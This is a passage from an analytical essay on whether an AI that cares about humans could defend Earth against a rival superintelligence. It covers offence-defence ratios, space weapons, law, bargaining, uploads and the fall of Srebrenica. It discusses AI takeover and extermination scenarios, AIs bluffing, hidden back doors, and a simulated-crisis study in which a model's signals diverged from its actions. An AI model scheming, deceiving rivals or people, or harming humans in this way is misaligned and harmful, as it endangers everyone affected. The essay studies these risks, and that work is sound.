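As an attack grows, the defender needs only a few more interceptors for each missile. Suppose P is 90 per cent and every surviving missile hits. Against 100 missiles, three interceptors for each one bring the expected number of hits down to 0.1. Against a million missiles, seven for each achieve the same result. So θ, counted in missiles, falls only from a third to a seventh while the attack grows ten-thousandfold. This assumes that interceptors miss independently. If one decoy can fool all of them, adding more does very little.

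Drone swarms might suit the defender better. Defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so enough of them might fill the space around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

### The worst balance is in the middle

Bressler and colleagues find that improvements in weapons that favour attack make states worse off only up to a point. In their model of two identical states, both do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires many arms and the wars that still happen are long and destructive. They do better if the advantage of offence grows further, because war, though likely, tends to be short, and the winner has no rival left to arm against.

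Once the states are at war, they arm most heavily when attackers and defenders with equal forces are equally likely to win, because an extra unit of arms then changes the odds most. When either attack or defense has a large advantage, the outcome depends more on who is attacking. Equal odds correspond to θ = 1, which many of the earlier examples used for convenience. That would be a mild assumption for a fight over Earth's sunlight, but two AIs fighting over everything they own would spend the most on weapons at about that value.

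Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none of them could easily conquer and hold much land. The fighting ended around 1600, after better organisation and new weapons had made conquest easier, and a long peace followed. Humans couldn't count on a similar benefit from weapons that made conquest easy, because the gains go to whichever side survives. If only one of two equal AIs cares about humans, a quick war gives humans roughly even odds that the AI that cares about them will win, even if the war leaves Earth unharmed.

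Leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941. A defence deters a rival only if it meets the condition under the rival's own estimate of θ. If the rival thinks defence is a quarter as effective as it really is, the caring AI needs four times as much of it, or has to show the rival how well it works.

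### What cyberattacks in 2026 can show

Cybersecurity is the one field in which AI has already improved both attack and defence. In early November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described how fast AI was helping people find and repair software flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws, but Horne warned that a large increase in incidents could follow within months.

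Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It found that AI had made attackers faster and more persistent, and let them work on a larger scale and more cheaply. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and their tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. Established security practices were not obsolete, but organisations that neglected the basics had less room for error. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also predicts that AI will make hostile groups quicker and more efficient without changing their goals much. In the terms used here, AI was lowering θ for careless defenders while V stayed about the same.

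The thousand patches fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which both sides find more and more flaws. They don't show how far along the curve defenders are, because nobody knows N. If the Linux kernel had 2,000 flaws left, a thousand repairs would fix half of them, but if it had 100,000, they would fix only 1%. The model also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. The attacks in the autumn are mostly evidence of what happens when they don't, and the NCSC's warning concerned organisations that neglect even the basics. A superintelligent defender would presumably not leave a known flaw open for months.

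This was already changing by December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. In response, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organisation. The agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, which would reduce N, the number of places to attack.

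The evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary precautions still help against attackers with cheap AI tools. We can't use it to estimate θ between two superintelligences, because neither would neglect those precautions. Even stopping nearly all attacks wouldn't be enough to protect Earth. If a shield stops 99 per cent of attempts, a rival that can try a thousand times will almost certainly succeed at least once. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all thousand, the shield must let through no more than about one attempt in 100,000.

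### A war between galaxies

The most detailed argument that defence has the advantage in space, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Beren, 2025), concerns a much larger war than one over Earth. The researcher Beren Millidge imagines two civilisations that have invented everything that known physics allows. One controls the Milky Way and the other controls Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. He considers three weapons the attacker could use.

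Lasers give no warning, because the beam is the first light to arrive. Beren thinks an attacker could focus 10³⁵ watts on a region a few hundred kilometres across. He says this would vaporise Earth in ten microseconds, though his own figures give about a millisecond. But the attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A habitat that occasionally changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then. If the attacker spread the beam over all the places the habitat might be, it would warm the habitat only slightly.

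Fast projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, a projectile launched from Andromeda arrives more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender only has to damage its sensors and push it slightly off course. A sideways push of one metre per second, a year before impact, makes it miss by more than 30,000 kilometres. Even if the defender's laser pushed only with the pressure of its light, the push would take roughly a hundred-millionth of the energy used to launch the projectile.

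Invasion ships must carry fuel to slow down on arrival, and for thousands of years their exhaust would show the defender where they were. They would then face an opponent whose factories were all nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

Beren concludes that conquering a prepared galaxy would usually take more energy than it could bring in, so a paperclip maximiser would do better to stay at home. He thinks the same holds for software in the long run, if both sides are fully advanced. But a galaxy is prepared only if its inhabitants have spread out into billions of habitats that keep changing course, and treat anything in a predictable orbit as expendable. Living this way slows communication and wastes some energy. A civilisation that stays close to its stars could lose most of what it has in the first strike.

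### A target that can't move

Earth is very unlike the prepared defender Beren describes. He warns that an advanced attacker could hit any planet by surprise from millions of light years away, because its orbit is so predictable. A rival in the Solar System would have an even easier task. Beren expects the defender's advantage to be slight between neighbouring stars, where light takes years to arrive instead of millions of years, and light takes only eight minutes to travel between the Sun and Earth.

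To dodge a beam, a target has to move by about its own width in the time light takes to reach the attacker and return. If the attacker is as far away as the Sun, the round trip takes about 1,000 seconds. A solar collector 100 metres wide could dodge by accelerating at about a fifty-thousandth of Earth's surface gravity. Earth would have to accelerate at more than twice its surface gravity, and a single dodge would take about nine times as much energy as dismantling the planet.

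Earth's size also makes projectiles harder to deflect. The defender has to push a projectile thousands of kilometres aside to make it miss a planet, but only about 50 metres to make it miss a small habitat. If the defender first notices a projectile when it is as far away as Neptune and travelling at nine-tenths of the speed of light, less than half an hour remains before impact. To protect Earth, the defender must then push the projectile sideways at almost four kilometres per second instead of one metre per second.

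A rival could also kill people with far less energy than it would need to dismantle the planet. Warming all of Earth's air by 50 °C takes about 2.6 × 10²³ joules, roughly a billionth as much. A rival with a millionth of the Sun's output could collect that in 11 minutes, or in about 19 hours if the ground and oceans absorbed a hundred times as much heat as the air. It could also use germs, a steered asteroid or dust that dims the sunlight, and the caring AI would have to guard against all of these.

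Armour could delay an attack. Beren thinks that shielding something immovable from a galaxy's lasers might take the mass of several stars, but a rival inside the Solar System would have far less power. The caring AI could put a disc of rock as wide as Earth and a kilometre thick in the path of the beam. Vaporising the disc would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, at ten megajoules per kilogram, so a rival with a millionth of the Sun's output would need almost four months. In that time the caring AI could attack the lasers. But the disc would protect Earth from only one direction, and a rival with half the Sun's output would vaporise it in about 20 seconds.

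### How likely defence is to win in space

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space in most respects. His reason is similar to Beren's: everything is far away, so whoever reaches some resources first can protect them with a small share of what they yield, unless an attacker is willing to use much more. One major objection he mentions is that the most efficient structures in space may be easy to attack because they are too large or delicate to change course quickly. Their owner would then have to devote a lot of resources to defending them or use something less efficient.

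Satellites already show the value of dispersal. Inkstick Media's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit decisively towards defence. An AI protecting Earth could, and probably would, spread out its own machines in the same way. That might keep the AI safe, but the eight billion people it wanted to protect would still be in one place unless it moved them.

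Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence will win in space, though he says he isn't an expert on the physics. He also notes that an AI with good values might have to protect frail biological humans, which a rival with other values wouldn't need to do. Even if the two had identical weapons and equally good defences for their machines, only the first would also have to guard a planet full of people. Greenblatt's 80 per cent is an estimate for resources in space in general and doesn't account for this difference, so the chance that Earth is easy to defend must be lower.

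Distance would help protect Earth if the caring AI controlled the whole Solar System and all its rivals were around other stars. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. It also notes that earlier periods when defence was strong, such as the eras of castles and trenches, ended when attackers found new methods. Neither distance nor a long warning protects Earth from a rival that already has collectors around the Sun.

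### Capturing Earth and destroying it

Greenblatt explains the advantage for defence in terms of keeping resources from others who want them. He treats separately the possibility that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. He thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that this is possible, but nobody would gain resources from it. To protect people, the caring AI must prevent destruction as well as capture, and θ can be very different for the two.

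If Earth is easy to attack, a rival that captures it will also find it hard to hold. A rival that wants Earth's sunlight has to keep its collectors between Earth and the Sun for many years. The collectors are large, thin and easy to find, so the caring AI can attack them with the same weapons that make Earth hard to defend. A rival that wants rock has to bring machines and protect them while they dig. A rival that only wants to kill people doesn't have this problem, because it can fire once and leave.

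According to Gwern's *Colder War*, a nuclear first strike was tempting early in the Cold War because attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, no defence could stop them, and the victim might not see them in time to retaliate. These conditions also describe such an attack on Earth well. More than half a century later, there is still no practical defence against more than a few missiles. Nuclear powers have survived mostly by threatening retaliation, and an AI that cared about humans would also have to consider doing so if it couldn't build a good enough defence.

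Destruction can protect the defender if it ruins what the attacker wants. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invader whose efforts damage the territory it is trying to take. If the prize is worth V and each unit the invader spends on the attack destroys δ units of that value, the most it could sensibly spend is V/(1 + δ). When δ is 1, that is half of V. This might restrain a rival early on, when the prize is factories and power stations with people living around them. It does little for people later, when a rival wants sunlight and rock, because those keep their value even if everyone is killed.

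Killing people may be the easiest way for a rival AI to capture the sunlight that reaches Earth. The caring AI defends Earth because people live there. If they die, it has no further reason to fight over 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, unless it has promised to retaliate or wants to discourage other attacks. So a defense that can stop a rival from occupying Earth, but not from killing the people there, may not deter a rival that wants to occupy it.

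An unprotected Earth would be well worth attacking in this way. If the rival values next year's energy one per cent less than this year's, all the future sunlight reaching Earth is worth about a hundred years' supply to it, or 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules. Killing people with heat takes about a twentieth of that much energy, even if the ground and oceans absorb a hundred times as much heat as the air.

A rival that weighs what it spends against what it gains still won't spend more than V, but with a larger energy supply it can deliver the same energy much faster. A rival with a millionth of the Sun's output needs 19 hours for the attack, and the caring AI could start shooting at its lasers within minutes. A rival with half the Sun's output could deliver the same energy in about a seventh of a second. Beren points out that equipment for sending power through space is much the same as a laser weapon,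 so the rival might already own most of what it needed. A larger energy supply doesn't change the value of the prize, but it can lower θ by leaving the defender no time to react, which raises V/θ, the defence needed to stop the attack.

### Defending against anything a rival could build

One proposal would require the caring AI to prepare for weapons that rivals haven't yet built. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers friendly AIs that work for governments, armies or companies with no interest in settling space. A hostile AI escapes from Earth and builds a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or steers a large asteroid towards it. AIs that had stayed on Earth couldn't stop this. The essay therefore proposes a rule of minimum viable defence: if resources can give someone a decisive advantage, defenders must mobilise enough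 of them to beat any weapon that others could build from the rest. A second version applies this to scientific discoveries that could become weapons.

Suppose the defenders hold a share s of the Sun's output and a rival could take everything else. To be at least an even match for it, they need θs to be as large as 1 − s, which means

s = 1 / (1 + θ)

Against a rival that counts costs and wants only Earth's sunlight, they need a defence worth V/θ.

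| θ | Share of the Sun's output needed to match any weapon | Share needed to deter a rival that wants only the sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 per cent | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | 50 per cent | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1/1000 | 99.9 per cent | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The proposal's requirement is far too high if rivals weigh costs and have little to gain, but the proposal is still right that defenders would have to leave Earth. Solar panels on all of Earth's land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, while the smaller requirement at θ = 1 is about 170,000 terawatts. A defender confined to the ground would have less than a twenty-eighth of the power it needed, even against the easiest kind of rival.

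The larger requirement makes sense for a rival that ignores its losses, such as Carlsmith's locusts, because only its strength limits the attack. It can also make sense for a rival that weighs its losses, if it is fighting for control of the whole Solar System and Earth is in the way. A rival's potential wealth also matters if it can use that wealth to strike before anyone can respond. The rule about scientific discoveries is harder to apply, because nobody can know how much research would be enough to anticipate every weapon.

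A commenter on the essay thought a giant laser would be easy to destroy. Even small pieces of debris can wreck a satellite, so an AI on Earth could break a huge, thin structure with a projectile, using far less energy than it took to build the laser. The commenter expected Earth to have the advantage until the AI in space became much more powerful. The author mostly agreed, but replied that the hostile AI could build its weapon farther away.

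The rival might not need a giant structure. Even from as far away as Neptune, a mirror about a metre wide can keep an infrared beam narrower than Earth. The rival could therefore spread a great many small lasers across the Solar System and keep them moving, and all of them could still hit the planet. Dispersal would then protect the attacker, whereas in Beren's war between galaxies it protects the defender. The caring AI's best chance would be to notice the lasers while the rival was still building them, which requires it to watch the whole Solar System but not to own half of it.

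## Cheaper ways to protect humans than guarding the whole Earth

Earth, with its eight billion people, is hard to guard because it can't be moved out of the way of an attack. An AI that cares about humans could avoid some of that work by keeping people behind defences it needs anyway, agreeing on rules with other AIs, offering rivals something in return for staying away, or leaving them fewer targets.

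### Defences the AI already needs

If a caring AI guards its own machines well enough that attacking them isn't worthwhile, it can protect people who live among those machines with almost no extra resources. Growing everyone's food under lamps would take about 8 × 10¹³ watts, if one per cent of the light ended up as food. For an AI with half the Sun's output, that adds four parts in ten trillion to the value of what it guards, and its defences have to grow in the same proportion. Extortion also becomes harder. A ransom can't exceed C, a small part of the AI's wealth, so defences that protect all of that wealth need little strengthening to protect the people too.

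But Earth may be far from those machines. If the AI's collectors orbit the Sun alongside Mercury, they never come within 75 million kilometres of Earth, so the AI would need a second shield, which would require the full V/θ.

Even if Earth is inside the AI's territory, it may be the weakest point. If a rival that breaks through there could then take everything else, the AI has to guard Earth as strongly as its most valuable machines. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a border, the force the defender needs grows with the number of places it has to cover. Suppose the AI uses 5 per cent of its resources to defend 10,000 such places, and Earth adds 2,000. Including Earth would take another 1 per cent of its resources, which is ten million times as much as a billionth of them. An AI with only slight concern for people would leave Earth outside its defences.

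Several AIs, including some that don't care about people but want to stop the same rival, might build defences together. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein think humans would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They argue that if one AI in ten shared human values, a large population of AIs would almost certainly include some advocates for humanity, while a single AI would have only a one-in-ten chance of being an advocate. Humans might also belong to an alliance as a weak member, as small states do. But if the AIs kept fighting one another, people could die as bystanders.

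Their model also shows why existing defences are valuable. An attack succeeds if the attacker needs less time to prepare than the defender's lag behind the attacker plus the defender's own preparation time. People who already live behind a finished shield avoid the risk that a new shield for Earth would come too late.

### Rules that AIs keep for their own sake

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer law to values* (2009) that people should worry less about what future robots want than about whether they obey the law. He compared living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Hanson expects that people could live comfortably on their savings if robots use the same law with humans as they do among themselves. A caring AI would then need almost no extra resources to protect people,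 because the AIs would already be enforcing the law for their own benefit.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They expect trade between humans and AIs to create so much value that neither side would want to end it by attacking. Trade could continue even if AIs were better at every job, as long as AIs were short of something that people don't use up. An AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers in exchange for energy. But an AI short of energy would do the work itself, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the power stations and let people starve. A rival that wants Earth's sunlight is short of energy, so trade would do little to restrain it.

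Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, thinks AIs might respect human property even if human labour were worthless. In *The case for AI property rights*, he compares this to the other 49 American states leaving Alaska its roughly $1 trillion of property. They could change the law and would easily win a war, but everyone would then wonder who was next. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked him in episode 48 (2026) why AIs wouldn't rob those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete too, and wouldn't want to set that precedent.

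Even a very small fear of being robbed next could be enough to make AIs leave humans alone. Suppose AIs own everything except the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could take that too and divide it in proportion to their wealth. Each AI's wealth would grow by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI would therefore be better off leaving humans alone if the precedent raised its own chance of losing everything by more than one in 2.2 billion. But if humans still owned half of everything, robbing them would double each AI's wealth, and an AI would be better off refusing only if taking part gave it a more than even chance of being robbed itself.

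There might also be no such fear. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting humans', just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking his hen's eggs. AIs might also inspect each other's minds to confirm that they would rob only humans. Assadi doubts that they could be so sure, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and an AI that several parties built to enforce a treaty might contain a hidden back door. Nobody knows yet how well superintelligences will be able to read one another's minds.

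A caring AI could also own Earth itself, an option these writers don't consider. If AIs respected only each other's property, this would protect Earth from the other AIs, just as a farmer's ownership of his hens protects them from his neighbours but not from him. People would have no rights of their own, and would be safe only as long as their owner cared about them and didn't sell Earth.

Somebody still has to enforce the rules. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by everyone in a large group to side with whoever is being robbed. This works as long as most of the group, weighted by power, keep the promise. A conspiracy to break it is hard to organise because anyone invited to join might report it. Law fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. With only two AIs, there is no majority to call on, so the caring AI still has to deter its rival alone.

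The essay also warns against any obvious line where the law might stop applying, such as separate laws for humans and machines. Humans could then lose the law's protection without any conspiracy, if everyone expected everyone else to side with the machines. Salib and Goldstein's proposal risks drawing such a line, because it would deny AIs some rights that people have, including unrestricted rights to reproduce and to keep their activities private. These limits are sensible, since AIs that could copy themselves freely or hide new abilities might soon have no need to cooperate. An AI that cared about humans would have to choose between rules that limit its rivals and rules that treat humans and AIs alike.

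The rules might also change. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AIs will increasingly shape the law as well as follow it, which could gradually disempower humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs permanent ownership of their own weights and the computers they need, partly to protect AIs from one another. That ownership would give AIs a reason to want property law, but not to keep the parts that protect people.

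### Paying a rival to stay away

If the caring AI is willing to give up more for Earth than Earth is worth to a rival, both would prefer some trades to a fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model in which war is a failure to bargain. Suppose two sides have equal chances of winning, and fighting would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect a war to yield 40 per cent of the original total, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than that.

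A caring AI can combine payment with a shield. Against a defence *d*, the most a rival can expect to gain by attacking is (√V − √(θd))², so it should accept slightly more than that to stay away. The AI's total cost is then

d + (√V − √(θd))²

This is lowest at d = θV/(1 + θ)², where it comes to

V / (1 + θ)

A shield alone costs V/θ. If θ is 1, adding payment halves the cost. If θ is 1/1000, adding payment reduces the cost from 1,000V to just under V, almost all of which is payment. At that θ, the earlier example of an AI with a millionth of the Sun's output would need about 0.045 per cent of its resources to protect Earth's sunlight, instead of 45 per cent. That is still 450 times too much for an AI that is willing to give up only a millionth of its resources.

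The sum assumes that the caring AI can make a final offer. If the rival can name the price instead, it can demand a ransom of nearly C.

It also assumes there is only one rival. A single shield deters every rival, but the AI has to pay each one separately. With *n* rivals, the lowest total cost is nV/(1 + nθ). At θ = 1/1000, ten rivals cost about 10V and a thousand cost 500V. As the number of rivals grows, the total approaches the cost of relying on a shield alone. Payment therefore saves the most when defence is weak and rivals are few. Paying may also attract new rivals, because an AI with no interest in Earth could pretend to want it.

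### When a deal breaks down

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. In Goldstein's model, if fighting destroys a fifth of the total and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects war to leave it with 56 per cent of the original total, and no deal can give both that much. Agreement becomes impossible once each side puts its own chances above 62.5 per cent. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would be especially likely to disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought. Two AIs might understand each other better, but their weapons would also be new, and both would have reasons to bluff.

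*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had language models play through simulated nuclear crises, hints at how AI signals might mislead. When the stakes were low, Anthropic's Claude matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. It went beyond them 70 per cent of the time in the middle range and 60 per cent at the highest levels. An opponent that learned to trust Claude's signals in minor disputes would have badly misjudged it in a major one. These were games between language models, so they are weak evidence of how superintelligences with real property to lose would behave.

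AIs might have better ways to show that they are being honest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that they could let others inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor to carry out a treaty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that an inspector could also commit to erasing any private information it was shown. The caring AI could then prove that its shield worked without revealing where it was weak. But the Center on Long-Term Risk also expects that early strategic pressure could lead AIs to fight before such methods were ready. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how countries could reassure each other about their AI, finds that verifying claims about AI systems still faces several unsolved technical problems.

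A rival that accepts resources in exchange for Earth may also come back for more. Goldstein points out that some bargains change who would win the next fight. He suggests that Israel and Syria could not agree on who should hold the Golan Heights in 1967 because the high ground would give its holder a decisive advantage. Giving a rival resources in exchange for Earth has the same problem early on. If two AIs each own half of everything and one gives the other a tenth of the total, the rival becomes one and a half times as strong as the caring AI and can demand more. Once the AIs are bargaining only over Earth's sunlight, transferring 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output hardly changes their relative strength.

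Sending the rival energy continuously would be safer than giving it a large amount once, because the rival would always have future energy to lose. The caring AI could send 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts from its own collectors, slightly more than the sunlight on Earth would yield, for as long as the rival stayed away. This works less well if the rival is about to become much stronger, because it may soon be able to take both Earth and the collectors. Goldstein notes that sudden shifts in power are especially dangerous, since the side falling behind may attack while it still can.

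Both sides also need to know exactly what the deal covers. Goldstein cites Schelling's observation that armies can often agree to stop at a coastline, because everyone can see where it is. Earth has similarly obvious boundaries, such as the top of its atmosphere or the orbit of the Moon. A limit on waste heat would be harder to agree on, because no particular number of watts stands out.

### Shelters, habitats and uploads

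In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet would use less, and keeping them only as uploads, which are working copies of their minds on computers, might use about a trillionth.

The main drawback of these measures for an AI is delay. Greenblatt thinks that sparing Earth by moving more growth into space would take less than three extra years, and probably less than one. Gathering everyone into shelters would probably take less than a month. Scanning people's brains would cause a similar delay, so he doesn't think keeping people physically alive would burden an AI much more than uploading them.

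His estimates don't include protection from a rival, and adding it makes the differences much larger. The table is for the earlier AI, which has a millionth of the Sun's output and is willing to give up a millionth of that, with θ = 1/1000. It assumes that an upload uses 100 watts, as a body does, and that the rival wants only energy.

| How people live | Energy a rival could take, as a share of the Sun's output | Defence that keeps the rival away, as a share of the AI's holding | Chance of surviving with what the AI would spend |
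|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 45 per cent | one in a million |
| In habitats, with food grown under lamps | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.02 per cent | 0.24 per cent |
| As uploads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0002 per cent | 24 per cent |

Moving people off Earth also leaves its rock and sunlight for the rival AI, which then has less reason to attack them, just as poachers have less reason to kill a rhino whose horn has been removed. Even if each person's share of a habitat weighed 1,000 tonnes, the habitats would take only about a billionth of Earth's mass.

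Habitats could also be easier to defend than a planet, which would raise θ. If a rival's lasers were as far away as the Sun, a habitat one kilometre wide could dodge them by accelerating at about a five-thousandth of Earth's gravity, too little for anyone inside to notice. Dodging all year would require changes of speed totalling about 60 kilometres per second, which would use a lot of fuel. If the lasers were ten times as far away, the total would be about 0.6 kilometres per second.

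At 63 megajoules per kilogram, launching eight billion people off Earth with a tonne of equipment each would take at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules, about what humanity now uses in a year. The habitats are a bigger obstacle, because the AI can't build them until it has a lot of industry in space, and by then Earth is already becoming less valuable to rivals. Underground shelters could be ready sooner, but they would be in the way of a rival that wanted to mine the planet.

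Uploads can be backed up. Suppose a rival has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any one copy of humanity. With ten copies in different places, at least one survives 65 per cent of the time. With a hundred, all are destroyed less than once in 30,000 attacks, unless a single flaw in the software lets the rival reach them all. But each backup also gives the rival another chance to steal a copy and hold everyone in it hostage, however many copies are safe elsewhere.

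### Whether people would call it survival

Many people would refuse to be uploaded. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as death unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He expects that an AI that cared enough to keep people alive would usually respect their wishes, since physical survival takes only slightly more resources. Several commenters disagreed. One thought many people, particularly religious ones, would find uploading more frightening than death. Another doubted that consent would mean much if an AI had made people choose between dying, living poorly in their bodies and living very well as uploads.

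*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the option requiring the fewest resources may be to digitise everyone and rebuild their bodies later, when the delay would matter less. Disagreement about this is partly about what a person is. One commenter on the essay said that a copy with his memories but not his point of view would be more like a twin brother. An AI willing to use very few resources on humans could skip the scanning and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That would preserve a future for the species but kill everyone now alive.

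An AI that cares slightly about people might not share their view of what counts as survival. One of Greenblatt's commenters pointed out that a plush toy can satisfy some people's wish for a pet. Similarly, an AI that only wants humans to exist might be satisfied with paused uploads of them. Greenblatt agrees that an upload nobody ever runs is dead, but expects AIs to run uploads if they have any reason to, because it takes so few resources.

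An AI that cares about humans has little reason to push them to upload their minds into computers unless it faces a rival AI. It then has a much stronger reason, because the same resources protect uploads far better than people on Earth. An AI that also cared about whales or forests would find it harder to reduce what it has to defend, because it would have to move or copy far more than one species.

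### Matching the method to the rival

No method works against every motive.

| What the rival wants | Defences the AI already needs | Shared rules | Payment | Smaller target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's light, rock or factories | work if people live inside them | work if other AIs enforce them | works best with few rivals | works, because people leave the prize behind |
| A ransom | work if people live inside them | work if they punish threats | encourages it | helps only if people become harder to reach |
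| Safety from humans | work if people live inside them | help if they allow inspection | works only if it outweighs the danger | helps if people become easier to monitor |
| Growth, whatever the losses | work while the AI can hold its territory | work only by force | makes the rival stronger | helps people hide or move away |
| Nothing from Earth, but its industry does damage | don't stop heat or shade over Earth | work well if breaches are easy to see | works, usually for a small sum | works, because people no longer need the climate |

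Moving people to habitats helps against extortion only by raising θ, because a ransom remains valuable however little space or energy people use. If θ reaches 2 in the habitats, the AI can spare the resources to deter an extorter completely, which it may never be able to do on Earth.

Payment and shared rules are most useful against careless rivals, which would lose little by agreeing. Against a rival that wants growth above all else, people's best chance may be to live deep inside territory that other AIs would defend anyway, in habitats that can move if that territory falls.

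## What real cases show about the price of upkeep and of protection

Nobody has seen one superintelligence protect humans from another, but governments and conservationists have often had to keep a weak group alive while somebody else wanted its land or bodies, and some of their records list spending on food and guards separately. We can use these records to check whether a protector who provides food also provides enough guards, and whether reducing what an attacker would gain works as well in practice as it does in a formula. We can't use them to learn how well lasers work against a planet.

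### Fed but not defended in Bosnia

In 1993, during the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council declared six places threatened by Bosnian Serb forces "safe areas". One was Srebrenica, a small town where most of the people were Bosnian Muslims. Serb forces captured it in July 1995 and murdered thousands of men and boys. In *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping for much of the war, examined how this happened despite a UN mandate to deter attacks.

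The UN's refugee agency delivered about 750 tons of aid a day to Bosnia throughout the war, and starvation was almost unknown. But the agency could rarely meet people's needs in the surrounded Bosniac enclaves, because Serb forces delayed its convoys and often blocked medical equipment and shelter materials. They also made money by trading with the people inside. From February 1993, American, French and German aircraft dropped supplies to places that convoys couldn't easily reach. In about a year and a half they flew 2,735 sorties and delivered almost 18,000 tons, or some 33 tons a day. Lorries could have carried that if nobody had stopped them, so by the test of the vanished AIs, the extra expense of using aircraft was a cost of protection.

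Soldiers were much harder to find. In June 1993 the commander of the UN force estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas "through strength" would take about 34,000 more troops. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali passed this on with a "light option" of around 7,600, which he said couldn't completely guarantee the areas' defence. The Security Council authorised the 7,600. The light option included no extra troops for Srebrenica, where the existing force was considered sufficient. The five countries that had sponsored the resolution, including the United States, Britain and France, at first offered no extra troops. Documents from the National Security Archive show that Britain's ambassador, David Hannay, saw the request for 30,000 or more as an attempt to undermine the idea of safe areas.

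This case tests the claim that concern for a weak group has two thresholds. The governments behaved much like an AI whose concern falls between them. They cared enough to feed people and provide part of a defence, but not all of it. By the earlier formula, a place with 22 per cent of a full defence has a 47 per cent chance of surviving. Four of the six safe areas survived, but this is little evidence for the formula, because the UN already had some troops there and Bosniac soldiers were fighting too. The UN force in Bosnia as a whole grew to more than 30,000 by mid-1995, but Srebrenica had only two or three companies of infantry for most of the period.

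The light option relied on the threat of air strikes to make up for the missing soldiers. But Serb guns could reach the convoys and peacekeepers, so the sponsors wanted the UN to use air strikes only with the greatest restraint. When NATO bombed targets near Sarajevo in May 1995, Serb forces took peacekeepers hostage. A caring AI could face the same problem if it supplied people through exposed routes or kept valuable machines among them without enough defences.

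Governments did eventually use much more force. After an attack on a Sarajevo market in August 1995, NATO began a large air campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, against the Bosnian Serb army. The massacre at Srebrenica had helped make these governments willing to give up more for the safe areas. This change came in time for Sarajevo, but if an AI guarded all of humanity in one place and lost it, no one would be left to benefit from a similar change.

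The comparison with AIs is weakest where it involves several protectors, because each sponsor could hope that another country would send the troops, whereas a lone caring AI would know that no one else would protect the humans. The Bosniacs could also have done more of the fighting if they had been better armed. In June 1993, six of the Security Council's 15 members voted to exempt the Bosnian government from an arms embargo, but the other nine abstained and the proposal failed. In a war between superintelligences, no weapon that humans could operate would matter much.

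### Guarding rhinos or removing their horns

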